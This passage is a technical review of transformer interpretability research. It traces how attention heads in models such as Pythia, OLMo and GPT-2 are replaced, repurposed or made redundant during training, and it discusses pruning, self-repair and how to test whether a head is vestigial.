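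In this account, the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one. The model keeps the earlier terms and adds others that change its predictions. The theory matched experiments with up to 50,000 samples, and it extends the curves to a trillion. Turnbull and Simon also substantially delayed memorisation in transformers by removing the higher-order statistics of the training rules while keeping the number of rules fixed. That supports their account of what transformers memorise, but it doesn't show that transformers leave the earlier solution untouched, and in the character task the first-layer heads clearly changed.

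New parts can also appear alongside the old ones. In a task with sequences from Markov chains, *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) found neurons that encoded particular memorised transitions in a later phase. It found none in an earlier phase, when the model inferred the transitions from the prompt.

### Does this happen in language models?

Nobody seems to have shown a language model losing in-context learning in this way. Singh and colleagues (2023) did not test large language models, and suggested the decline might be slow in such models because text contains many different words, most of them rare. They found the decline in small transformers that classified token embeddings from LLaMA models, but those transformers were learning fixed labels, not predicting text.

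*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and 7B from 21 billion and 42 billion training tokens, respectively, to about 4 trillion. On prompts with recurring labels, both models ranked the label first at every checkpoint. In the 1B model, ablating 16 duplicate-token heads removed this preference even at the first checkpoint. Both models therefore kept using labels from context through a long training run, at least on a simple test with 30 prompts of each kind.

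Language models can still replace one way of using the prompt with another. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models made-up word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", with examples of three of the four combinations of size and number. If "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many, the correct form for many big wugs is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the nearest example, a single big object, would answer "wug-or-um".

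Early in the training of OLMo-2-7B, blocking attention to the misleading "-um" affected the model's choice more than blocking attention to the word "many". Between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens, blocking attention to "many" came to have the larger effect. The model did not choose the correct form more often than chance until much later, at about 1.5 trillion tokens. Both answers depend on endings that change with every prompt, so the model was not switching to memorised answers.

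In-context learning should last in language models because they still need it for names like the Plover that appear only in the current text. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) likewise found that, in a two-layer model that could use either strategy, only in-context learning worked on the rare part of the data. Competition between the strategies should matter more for common pairs, which the model can learn with either one.

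A language model could therefore stop using the prompt for familiar associations but still use it for new names. Tests with made-up labels would miss this change. Researchers could look for it by testing successive checkpoints on prompts that contradict common associations, as the swapped labels do for X and Y.

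## What happens to a language model's heads after others take over their first job?

OLMo-2 kept using the labels in its prompts through about 4 trillion tokens of training, but it may not have relied on the same heads throughout. One head can take over another's job while the model's predictions hardly change, so researchers have to work out what each head does at several checkpoints to detect the switch.

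### Phrases that move from one head to another

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* did this for a two-layer attention-only model like the one Hoogland and colleagues studied, comparing step 8,500 with step 50,000, the end of training. The paper labels each head by its layer and its position in that layer, both counted from zero, so head 0:7 is the eighth head in the first layer.

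To find a head's job, the researchers replaced its output with that output's average and looked through 100,000 samples of training text for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. They then sorted these tokens by whether each completed a repeated sequence, a pair of brackets, or a common sequence with or without gaps.

At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped to predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago" and "one year ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 did this, although it had shown no sign of involvement at step 8,500. Head 0:0 still helped with "ago" only where it completes a word, as in "Santiago" or "archipelago". It had also largely stopped spreading its attention over all the single spaces in the preceding text, as it had tended to do at step 8,500.

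A second-layer head is probably better suited to this job. Whether "ago" follows "years" depends on what came before "years", and a second-layer head can read what first-layer heads have recorded about the earlier tokens. A first-layer head can use only the tokens themselves and their positions.

Head 0:7 changed more. At step 8,500 it helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald", "transient" and "transformation", and comparisons such as "more … than", in which the tokenizer splits "than" into "th" and "an". By the end of training, head 1:1 had taken over the comparisons, and those words were no longer among the tokens most affected by ablating 0:7. Ablating it now did the most damage to predictions of closing brackets, quotation marks and similar patterns. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 also handled short common sequences before becoming the model's two previous-token heads.

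These lists have a fixed length, so an item can drop off even if the head helps with it as much as before. Suppose ablating 0:7 raises the loss on "Fitzgerald" by 0.5 nats at both checkpoints. If it also raises the loss on a thousand closing brackets by 1 nat each at the second checkpoint, the brackets displace "Fitzgerald" from the list.

A different measurement suggests that the first-layer heads did lose information. The researchers estimated each head's LLC again, but with a one-layer transformer supplying the text to be predicted. A one-layer model can produce bigrams and simple multigrams but nothing that takes two layers, so this version of the LLC reflects how much a head's weights encode about simple multigrams. It began to fall for the first-layer multigram heads during stage LM3 (steps 6,500 to 8,500), while it was still rising for second-layer heads. The second-layer values fell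 later, but much less. The first-layer decline surprised the researchers because their ablations showed those heads working mainly on multigrams throughout training.

### From predicting tokens to helping the next layer

If the first-layer heads gave up some simple sequences, the clearest example of what they did instead is head 0:7, which might supply information that head 1:5 uses to match brackets. Head 1:5 attends to the opening bracket, and bracket patterns account for 98% of the tokens most affected by ablating it. At the end of training, ablating 0:7 damages much the same tokens, even though 0:7 has a diffuse attention pattern and doesn't single out the opening bracket.

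Such help would be useful with nested brackets. In "(red [green] blue", the square bracket is already closed and the round one is not, so a correct continuation has to close the round one. A head that simply attended to the latest opening bracket would pick the square one instead.

To test the idea, the researchers used path patching, which changes one route through the model at a time. Ordinary ablation wouldn't work because it removes a head's effect on everything after it. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, but only in the input to 1:5. Every other part of the model received the normal outputs, so any damage had to pass through 1:5.

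This raised the loss on synthetic sentences with nested brackets, starting around when the first-layer heads seemed to change jobs. It did some harm on sentences with unnested brackets during stage LM4 (steps 8,500 to 17,000) but had little effect by the end of training. Composition scores, which measure how much one head reads from another, also changed at about the time of this apparent change in jobs. The scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fell in LM2 and rose again in LM4, while those between the multigram heads and the induction heads began to fall.

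Head 0:7 is therefore a good example of a repurposed head. It lost its first pattern of effects and acquired a new one, and the new effect has a plausible route to the output. However, the path patching covers the first-layer multigram heads as a group and only one receiving head, so it doesn't establish how much 0:7 contributes by itself.

The "ago" handover is less certain. Head 0:0 gave up only part of its job, and no evidence links this change to the bracket circuit. Head 0:0 may also still be able to predict "years ago" when 1:0 doesn't. Ablating 1:0 alone and then both heads together would show whether 0:0 has kept this ability as a backup.

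### Induction heads replace one another

Language models hundreds of times larger show similar turnover. Xu tested every head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B at each checkpoint, instead of tracing the final induction heads backwards. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity score for the induction target was at least 50, which corresponds to about 16% of the head's attention in the 256-token sequences used.

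Xu compared the first circuit with the final one by dividing the number of heads in both by the number in either, which is called the Jaccard overlap. In Pythia, two heads were in both circuits, three dropped out, and one joined later, so the overlap was 2/6, or 0.33. The overlap was also 0.33 in OLMo, and it was 0.29 in OLMoE. Selectivity thresholds from 30 to 100 gave overlaps between 0.2 and 0.5.

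The same ratio can result from different histories. OLMo's induction circuit grew to three heads without losing any, so no head was replaced. In OLMoE and Pythia, some of the strongest early heads weakened. OLMoE's two strongest induction heads when the circuit formed, 7:15 and 6:1, fell from scores of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. The share of their attention that these scores measure fell from almost 40% to about 1% or less. Pythia's head 5:7 was nearly tied for first when the circuit formed, with a score of 164, and ended near the threshold of 50. Meanwhile, OLMoE's head 9:8 rose from 25 to 165, and Pythia's 7:0, which was not in the first circuit, reached 113.

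In OLMoE, the set of heads that attended to the current token also changed. At a threshold of 50, there were 37 such heads at first and 44 at the end, but 22 of the original heads no longer met the threshold and 29 new ones did. The two dense models (which lack OLMoE's many alternative MLPs) showed little such turnover outside their induction circuits. Attention sinks only accumulated, as described earlier.

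The boundary between heads inside and outside the induction circuit is less sharp than the word "circuit" suggests. In Pythia, between 33 and 43 heads had induction scores above chance at the checkpoints from step 5,000 onwards, although only three passed the threshold of 50 at the end. The turnover is therefore among the strongest heads in a much larger group that attends to the induction target at least a little. This could make replacement easy, because when a strong head fades, many weaker heads already do some of the same work. Xu's measurements don't test that explanation.

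### Two different endings

A head that no longer attends to the induction target might still help the model do induction. To test this, Xu zeroed the fading heads, both when the circuit formed and at the end of training, and measured accuracy on the random-token induction test.

| Heads ablated | Change at formation (points) | Change at end (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia: three fading heads, now sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
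| Pythia: final induction circuit | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: all fading heads | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: 6:1, now a duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: 10:2, now a sink head | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |

The contrast between OLMoE's heads 10:2 and 6:1, mentioned at the beginning, suggests that what a head turned into predicts its effect better than which model it belongs to. From the two groups of fading heads alone, one might instead conclude that dense models replace their induction heads and mixture-of-experts models like OLMoE don't.

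By the definitions used here, the sink heads are retired, at least on this task, and head 6:1 is repurposed. OLMoE's head 7:15 also became a duplicate-token head, but Xu tested it only as part of the group.

Xu argues that finding an earlier occurrence of the current token is a step of induction, and that 6:1 therefore changed jobs within the same circuit. The induction circuit described earlier doesn't need a duplicate-token head, because the induction head finds the right position itself, using what a previous-token head has recorded. The best evidence for Xu's view comes from OLMoE's head 3:15, which was a duplicate-token head throughout training and never showed an induction pattern. Ablating it still lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads from the same layer.

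This shows that duplicate-token heads matter for the task, but not how. Such a head might pass on the position of the earlier occurrence, so that a later head attends to the position just after it. Or it might only signal that a repeat is under way, which makes later heads more likely to copy. Path patching from 6:1 to the induction heads could help distinguish these explanations.

The drop from −10.2 to +0.3 exaggerates what happened to Pythia's fading heads. At the end of training, the models got only about 4–5% of the test sequences right, so no ablation could have lowered accuracy by more than about 5 points. Accuracy must have been at least 10.2% at formation for ablation to lower it by 10.2 points, so the models must have become worse at this artificial test as training continued. It is fairer to compare heads within the final checkpoint, where ablating the fading heads changed accuracy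 by +0.3 points and ablating the final circuit changed it by −3.8. For OLMoE's 6:1, the loss of 3.1 points was more than half of the remaining correct answers.

Low accuracy also makes the results noisy, so Xu compared each final ablation with four to eight ablations of random heads from the same layers. The effect of ablating 6:1 was 5.5 standard deviations below the random average, while the effect of ablating 10:2 was only 1.1 below. Only OLMoE had induction heads that became duplicate-token heads, so it is unclear how common this change is.

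The test also uses only random tokens, so Pythia's three sink heads may still do something useful on ordinary text, like the Llama 2 7B head that becomes active on computer code.

One of those three heads, 5:7, also hasn't clearly given up its old job. Its score near 50 means that it still gives about a sixth of its attention to the induction target, even though ablating all three heads together makes no measurable difference. It might still be doing some of its old computation to no effect. Measuring what it writes to the residual stream at those positions would help to settle this.

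### Do induction heads turn into heads that recognise tasks?

Researchers have also proposed a change of job involving function-vector heads. When a prompt gives examples such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing", these heads carry information about the task, here naming a country's capital, which helps the model continue "Egypt" with "Cairo". The model can't copy this answer because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

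Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, cite what they describe as correlational evidence from Yin and Steinhardt that heads with strong induction patterns later become other kinds of head that support in-context learning. If many function-vector heads were once induction heads, the induction stage might have prepared them for the later job. But the same heads might instead suit both jobs, for instance because of their depth, without the first job helping with the second.

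Şahin and colleagues tested something close to this by discouraging induction during training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings and ignored its errors wherever an earlier pair of tokens in the same text would have let an induction head predict the next token. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. At step 5,000, the model continued repeated sequences of random tokens with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random left accuracy at 93.5%, so the drop came from ignoring those particular tokens.

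The resulting model had fewer and weaker induction heads, but it still developed function-vector heads, and these still mattered for tasks in which the model can't copy the answer. On 34 such tasks, with prompts whose examples didn't contain the correct answer, this model averaged 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the normal model. Both models acquired these abilities at about the same point in training.

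Function-vector heads can therefore form without a strong induction stage. A weak one might still be necessary, since the training method reduced induction without eliminating it. The experiment also doesn't rule out that induction heads often become function-vector heads in normal training. If they do, they are repurposed even though other heads could have done the job.

### Two heads that matter at different times

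In Pythia 14M, *Start Making Sense(s)* found two heads in layer 3 that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that clarifies it, for example from "lamb" to "marinated", which signals a different meaning than "friendly" would. The paper scored the model on how well its vectors for "lamb" in different sentences matched people's judgements of how related the meanings were. The model came close to its final score by step 2,000, about 1.4% of the way through training, and both heads' attention to the clarifying word roughly tracked that score.

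One of these heads mattered early in training and the other mattered later, which looks like a handover. If the early head kept attending to the clarifying word after removing the head had stopped mattering, it is a vestige or a backup. If it stopped attending to that word, it is either unused or doing something else.

The early head's first job may also have been simpler than it seems. In the main test sentences, the clarifying word always comes right before the ambiguous one, so a head that just attends to the previous token would do well without responding to ambiguity. The behaviour of the heads in this small model proved fragile when the researchers moved the clarifying word or changed its part of speech. The early head might therefore have been attending to the previous token all along, and other heads might later have made that information less important for distinguishing meanings.

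### A later head that opposes earlier copying

A new head can also counteract the effect of older heads. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model should continue with "Mary", which appears once, rather than "John", which appears twice.

In Pythia 160M, the share of prompts on which the model preferred the right name fell to 32% at step 2,000, below the 50% expected from guessing, and later rose almost to 100%. Its general predictions improved throughout this period, with the loss on a fixed sample of text falling from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The same dip appeared in the 410M and 1B models and in nine other 160M training runs, where the lowest share averaged 28%. At the low point, the 160M model wasn't confident in either name, giving "John" a probability of about 2.4% and "Mary"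 about 1.2%.

The preference for "John" came partly from heads that copied that name. Dahiya and Blondin selected 21 of the model's 144 heads using one set of prompts and tested them on prompts with other names and sentence templates. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's by 0.80. The increase was 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model.

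That doesn't yet show that the heads copy names, since they might just favour whichever name is repeated. To test this, Dahiya and Blondin changed only what these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, replacing it with what they would read if another name were there. The original name's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's rose by 2.3, so the heads were passing on the name they read.

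To find out what later corrected the error, they looked for the head in the final model whose removal most weakened the preference for the right name. They found head 8:9, which attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit for "John". They then examined the same head at earlier checkpoints.

| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
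| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (low point) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head did almost nothing in this role when the model was most wrong, and its attention shifted within the next thousand steps. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 hardly helped, and the model was right on only 36% of prompts. The head therefore had to learn a new computation rather than just strengthen its existing one.

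Dahiya and Blondin then copied the final weights of head 8:9 into the model at step 2,000, changing nothing else. The right name's average logit advantage rose from −0.75 to +0.85, and the model preferred the right name on 69% of prompts. This closed 35% of the gap between the early and final models. In the 410M and 1B models, the same procedure closed 68% and 41% of the gap, while transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed 11% at most. One head thus supplies much, but not all, of the correction. When 8:9 was replaced with its average in the final 160M model, the model still preferred the right name on 78% of prompts.

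The same sequence recurred in two separately trained GPT-2 models, although the suppressing head was different in each. A similar dip occurred in factual recall. In prompts that stated the capitals of two countries and then returned to the first, the model ranked the right capital higher 57% of the time at step 512, 8% at step 3,000 and 92% at the end. The head that later suppressed the wrong capital had almost no effect during the dip. Dahiya and Blondin didn't look for copying heads on this task, so it is unknown whether those heads caused the dip. Subject–verb agreement showed no comparable reversal.

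Why copying comes first is an open question, but a reasonable guess is that it is the right rule more often. Dahiya and Blondin trained tiny transformers on three-symbol sequences. In 90–98% of the sequences, the right answer was the last symbol. In the rest, the first and last symbols matched and the right answer was the middle one. All ten models fell below chance on these exceptions during training. As with common and rare tokens in the bigram gradient, the more common rule contributes more to the gradient, so a model can learn it first and apply it to cases where it gives the wrong answer.

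### Does the early copying persist?

If 8:9 simply cancelled the copying heads, those heads would still be writing "John" in the final model, and replacing their outputs should still help. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of the same 21 heads at later checkpoints, the benefit was much smaller and no longer consistent. In a related test, they replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt that had a different name at the first mention, and found that the heads had become useful to the 160M model by the end of training.

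This rules out the simple explanation that the harmful effect stays the same and a new head outweighs it. It doesn't show that the heads stopped copying, because at least three explanations are consistent with it.

The heads may have stopped copying names, or they may still copy names but attend to "Mary" instead of "John", in which case copying would now help. The second possibility is plausible because the circuit that earlier researchers found in GPT-2 Small contains both heads that move candidate names to the end of the sentence and heads that suppress the repeated name.

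The heads may instead still copy "John", with 8:9 offsetting their effect. Twelve of the 21 heads are in layers before 8:9, so it can read their output. Suppose the copying adds 2 to the logit of "John" and 8:9 subtracts 2 in response. Replacing the copying heads' outputs would then remove both effects and leave the logit unchanged, even though the heads normally copy "John". To test this, an experimenter could replace the copying heads' outputs while holding the output of 8:9 at its normal value. If the logit of "John" fell, the heads would still be copying it.

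Another result fits the second and third explanations better than the first. When Dahiya and Blondin disrupted the model's internal state at the second "John", the right name's logit advantage rose by 0.95 at the low point but fell by 4.1 at the end of training. The final model therefore depends on information that had made the early model's predictions worse. Head 8:9 needs it to find the repeated name, and other heads may use it to find "Mary".

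Names often recur in ordinary text, so copying a recent name is usually a good guess. Even if the copying persists, then, it may not be a vestige, because these heads may have been useful on other text the whole time. In that case, the test sentences would be an exception that the model later learned to handle with another head.

### Which fates the heads met

| Heads | Change | Fate |
| --- | --- | --- |
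| 0:7 in the two-layer model | Word completions to bracket support | Repurposed |
| 0:1 and 0:4 in the two-layer model | Short sequences to previous token | Repurposed |
| 0:0 in the two-layer model | Lost "years ago", kept "Santiago" | Partly replaced, still in use |
| Pythia 1B's fading induction heads | Induction to sink | Retired on this test, one perhaps partly a vestige |
| OLMoE's 10:2 | Induction to sink | Retired on this test |
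| OLMoE's 6:1 | Induction to duplicate token | Repurposed |
| Pythia 14M's early disambiguation head | Removal stopped mattering as much | Undecided |
| Pythia 160M's name-copying heads | Harmful at first, later useful | Repurposed, or the same job in a changed model |

No head in the table counts as erased, because attention patterns and ablations can't show that a function is beyond recovery. Dahiya and Blondin's transplant method would allow a version of the recovery test described at the beginning. An experimenter could put the early query and key matrices of OLMoE's 6:1 into the final model and see whether the head copies again. Weights from the end of training worked in a Pythia model at step 2,000, which is encouraging because the rest of that model changed a great deal after that step.

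## Do finished models carry leftovers from early training?

Researchers can often remove many attention heads from a trained transformer without making it noticeably worse. These heads could be leftovers from early training, but to find out, researchers would have to check whether the model relied on them earlier, and most studies that remove heads look only at the finished model.

### How many heads a model can lose

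Pruning means removing components from a trained model, usually to make it smaller or faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) pruned a large English-to-French translation model whose encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, has six layers of 16 heads. They zeroed these 96 heads one at a time and measured the change in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The full model scored 36.05. Only eight heads made a statistically significant difference when zeroed individually, and for four of those the score rose.

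Removing many heads together did more damage than removing them one at a time. Michel and colleagues ranked all the heads in the model by how sensitive the loss was to each, then removed them in order, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads without a noticeable drop in performance, and about 40% of the heads in BERT, which they tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. The 20% is far lower than the share of encoder heads that looked unnecessary when removed one at a time, which was over 90%. The comparison isn't exact, because the 20% also covers the heads that connect the decoder to the encoder, which proved much harder to remove.

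Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a far larger share of heads. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and added a penalty for every gate that stayed open. This removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model and lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. The last heads removed were mostly specialised, such as those that attend to a neighbouring word or to a verb's subject.

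However, the encoder kept training while the gates closed, so the surviving heads could take over work from the others. Voita and colleagues saw this happen when heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. Their result shows how few heads an encoder needs after retraining, but it is weaker evidence of how many were idle beforehand.

They also trained small models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned ones. With 26 heads instead of the original 144, the model trained from scratch scored 28.41, compared with 28.90 for the pruned model and 29.6 for the full one. Extra heads may therefore help during training even if the finished model can do without them. Some might serve a useful function early on that other heads later take over. Or having more heads might make it more likely that a few start in a good position to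 learn.

Pruning has hurt performance more in recent language models. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, compared several methods for removing a quarter of the heads from Llama 3.1 8B without retraining. Four existing methods lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 70.6% to between 45% and 57%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 49.7% to less than 3%.

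Liu and Liu's own method kept 61.5% on TriviaQA and 36.2% on GSM8K, but it removes only the query and key matrices in the top eight layers. It keeps W_V and W_O, so each position still passes its own vector through them, and the method's smaller losses don't show that the model could do without those heads entirely.

Single heads matter less, with some exceptions. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) tested models on maths problems and reports that removing one head often left accuracy unchanged or raised it. But removing one particular head in the first layer brought accuracy close to zero.

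### Why a removable head need not be a leftover

Two heads may do the same job at the same time. Suppose that each adds 3 to the logit of the right token, which has a probability of 50% without them. The probability is then 95.3% with one head and 99.8% with both. Removing one head raises the loss by 0.05 nats, and removing both raises it by 0.69, about 15 times as much. Testing heads one at a time would therefore make both look nearly useless, although both are working. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) similarly criticizes early pruning methods for scoring heads in isolation and ignoring overlap between them.

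A head may also help only with text that the test doesn't include. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, 2026) trained an on-off gate for each of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL while leaving the model's weights unchanged. The gates switched off 729 heads, yet perplexity on WikiText improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Switching off 729 random heads instead raised it to about 147.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that most of the heads were useless or harmful. Choosing which heads to keep is itself a form of training on Wikipedia text, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report performance only on the benchmark that guided each choice. When they used LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the gates switched off a different, smaller set of 558 heads.

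The 729 heads that seemed redundant on Wikipedia also helped GPT-2 XL recall other text it had memorised. Before pruning, the model could reproduce the next 32 tokens exactly, given the first 32, for 5,540 passages from a web-text collection. After pruning, it could do so for only 473, a drop of 91.5%. This drop overstates the damage to each prediction, because a single wrong token makes the whole passage count as a failure. If errors were independent, a model that got each token right 92.6% of the time would still reproduce only about 473 of the 5,540 passages.

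Some removable heads may never have been useful. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller German-to-English model after every epoch of training. After one or two epochs, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads seemed about equally important. From the tenth epoch on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its BLEU score.

This pattern would appear if some heads lost an early job, or if they never improved on a small early contribution while others became much better. Michel and colleagues measured how many heads the model could lose at each epoch but did not follow individual heads, so their result fits both explanations.

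Sok and colleagues propose that attention sinks explain redundancy in language models. Many removable heads may act as sinks at the end of training, but a sink head could be a former induction head or one that never had another function.

### Heads that step in when others are missing

Ablation can also change what the rest of the model does. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small chooses "Mary" in sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the drink. Three heads in the later layers, which the researchers call name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three heads with averages from sentences that mention three unrelated names, the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%.

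Other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct effect after the ablation and named them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four behaved much like ordinary name movers, two copied both names, and two copied "John". They suspected that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts.

Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without it (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). On 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on another prompt. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. For ablations in the middle layers, changes in later layers restored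 about 70% of the lost logit.

Some of that 70% came from MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer. When an attention layer no longer raised that logit, these MLPs lowered it less. Taking over a job and cancelling less are different mechanisms, but they look the same in an ablation test. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit:

| Mechanism | Head present | Head ablated |
| --- | --- | --- |
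| Backup | Head adds 1, later layer adds 0, total 1 | Later layer adds 1, total 1 |
| Cancellation | Head adds 1, later layer subtracts 1, total 0 | Later layer adds 0, total 0 |

In both rows, ablating the head leaves the total unchanged. But the head does useful work in the first row, while in the second its work has no net effect, as might be true of a vestige. McGrath and colleagues describe both cases with a similar toy model and warn against assuming that a component is unimportant because ablating it has little effect.

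Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text and checked whether the rest of the model compensated. They compared each head's direct effect, the amount the head itself adds to the correct token's logit, with the change in that logit after ablation. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

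Rushing and Nanda found that models from several families compensate for the removal of an attention head, including Pythia 1B, which they tested on a million tokens of text. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. Models seemed to compensate little for the removal of induction heads and previous-token heads, although Rushing and Nanda describe this as anecdotal.

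Part of the effect comes from normalisation rather than from other components taking over. Just before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes the rest 2% larger. The logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect.

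They also report that the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small move names on other text without any ablation, so these heads do more than back up other heads. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can do the same task and that the first to do it signals to the others that the task is done.

A backup head could be a former name mover that better heads displaced. If so, it should do more of the copying at some earlier checkpoint than at the end of training. The experiments on backup heads used finished models, so they can't show whether this happened.

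### What would prove that a head is a vestige

To show that a head is left over from early training, an experimenter would first need to find an early checkpoint where ablating it makes the model worse. They would then follow the head to the end of training and record both where it attends and what it outputs, since the two can change separately. The output might also change direction because the whole model has changed how it represents tokens, so it is better to compare the output's effect on later heads or on the logits than to compare raw vectors.

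Ablating a vestigial head at the end of training should do no measurable harm on a broad range of text. Average loss is a poor test of this, because removing a head that saves 2 nats on one token in every 100,000 raises the average by only 0.00002 nats, which few experiments would detect. Rushing and Nanda instead study the 2% of tokens on which a head's direct effect is largest. For a suspected vestige, an experimenter could test the tokens that the head helped most at the early checkpoint and search for others that it helps now.

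The next test is for duplicates and backups. The experimenter could ablate the old head together with the heads that seem to have replaced it, then ablate the replacements alone and compare the damage. Extra damage when the old head is also ablated would mean it can still contribute. To find out whether it contributes in normal use, the experimenter would have to check what later layers do with its output in the intact model, because backup and cancellation differ only there.

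Reviving the head's old function would also help, by confirming that the head still does its old computation. If a later component cancels the head's output, blocking that component should let the output affect the model's predictions again. If later layers merely ignore the output, the experimenter could restore the early versions of the components that used to read it.

A head that resumes its old function when its replacements are removed would be both a vestige and a backup, provided that its old computation runs all along. It can be both because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, the ability to survive an ablation doesn't help a model in normal operation, when nobody removes its heads.

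*Start Making Sense(s)* carried out the first steps for heads that link an ambiguous word to a word that clarifies it. It examined Pythia 14M at all 154 public checkpoints, ablated the heads it identified, and repeated the developmental analysis in models trained from other random seeds. Its tests use 504 pairs of short sentences about ambiguous nouns, so a head that doesn't help with them could still be useful on ordinary text.

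The class-selective neurons in image classifiers that Ranadive and colleagues called vestigial come closest to meeting the full standard. But suppressing them from the fifth epoch onwards gave the network the rest of training to adjust, so the drop in performance may have been small partly because other neurons took over.

None of these three cases passes every test. Zhong and colleagues found extra circles in a model of modular addition, but it is only a conjecture that these circles were useful early in training. Head 5:7 in Pythia 1B still partly attends to its old induction target, but Xu tested it only on random tokens and did not measure the head's output.

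### Early structure that a model still needs

Early structure can also persist because later structure depends on it. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, tested this by building an aid into the attention scores and then trying to take it away. They used a positional prior, a bias that makes some distances between tokens more attractive whatever the tokens are:

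s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d + g × B(i − j)

B is a learned table with an entry for each distance, and the gate g, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the table contributes. The models also had a gated bias based on token similarity, but it made almost no difference on the main task.

That task was associative recall, in which a model might read the pairs "k 4, m 7, p 2" and then have to give the value that goes with "m". The model had two layers of four heads and about 35,000 parameters. When it could set its own gates during training, it reached 77.2% accuracy, but this fell to 9.5% when Yang and colleagues set the gates to zero. They then compared several ways of training a model to work without the prior.

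| Training | Accuracy with gates at zero |
| --- | --- |
| Model sets its own gates | 9.5% |
| Gates at zero throughout | 9.1% |
| Gates at 0.5 until step 600, then a gradual fade to zero by step 1,050 | 73.4% |
| Abrupt switch to zero at step 600 | 9.7% |
| Abrupt switch to zero at step 1,050 | 29.3% |
| Model sets its own gates, then trains for 2,550 more steps at zero | 17.8% |

The model trained with a gradual fade did almost as well without the prior as the freely trained model did with it. The last model in the table had as many training steps without the prior as the faded one, so the number of these steps can't explain the difference. Gradual fades also worked with other start times and several other shapes, but a fade in two large steps reached only 21.2%.

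Yang and colleagues attribute this to how far the best weights move when the gate changes. During the fade, the gate falls by only about 0.001 per step, so the best weights move slightly and training can follow them. A sudden switch can leave the model in a region where the gradient no longer leads towards a solution. In a freely trained model, the prior already does so much of the retrieval that the other weights may get little useful signal for learning it. This explanation fits the comparisons, but the experiments do not measure directly how far the best weights move.

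The prior seems to have been more a scaffold for the final circuit than an early version of it. Yang and colleagues followed three faded models in detail and found that individual heads first became important for accuracy around step 1,200, after the prior had gone. The attention that carries the retrieval first became strong around step 1,500. The heads involved differed between models, but the timing was the same. The prior must therefore have left the weights in a state that let the circuit form later.

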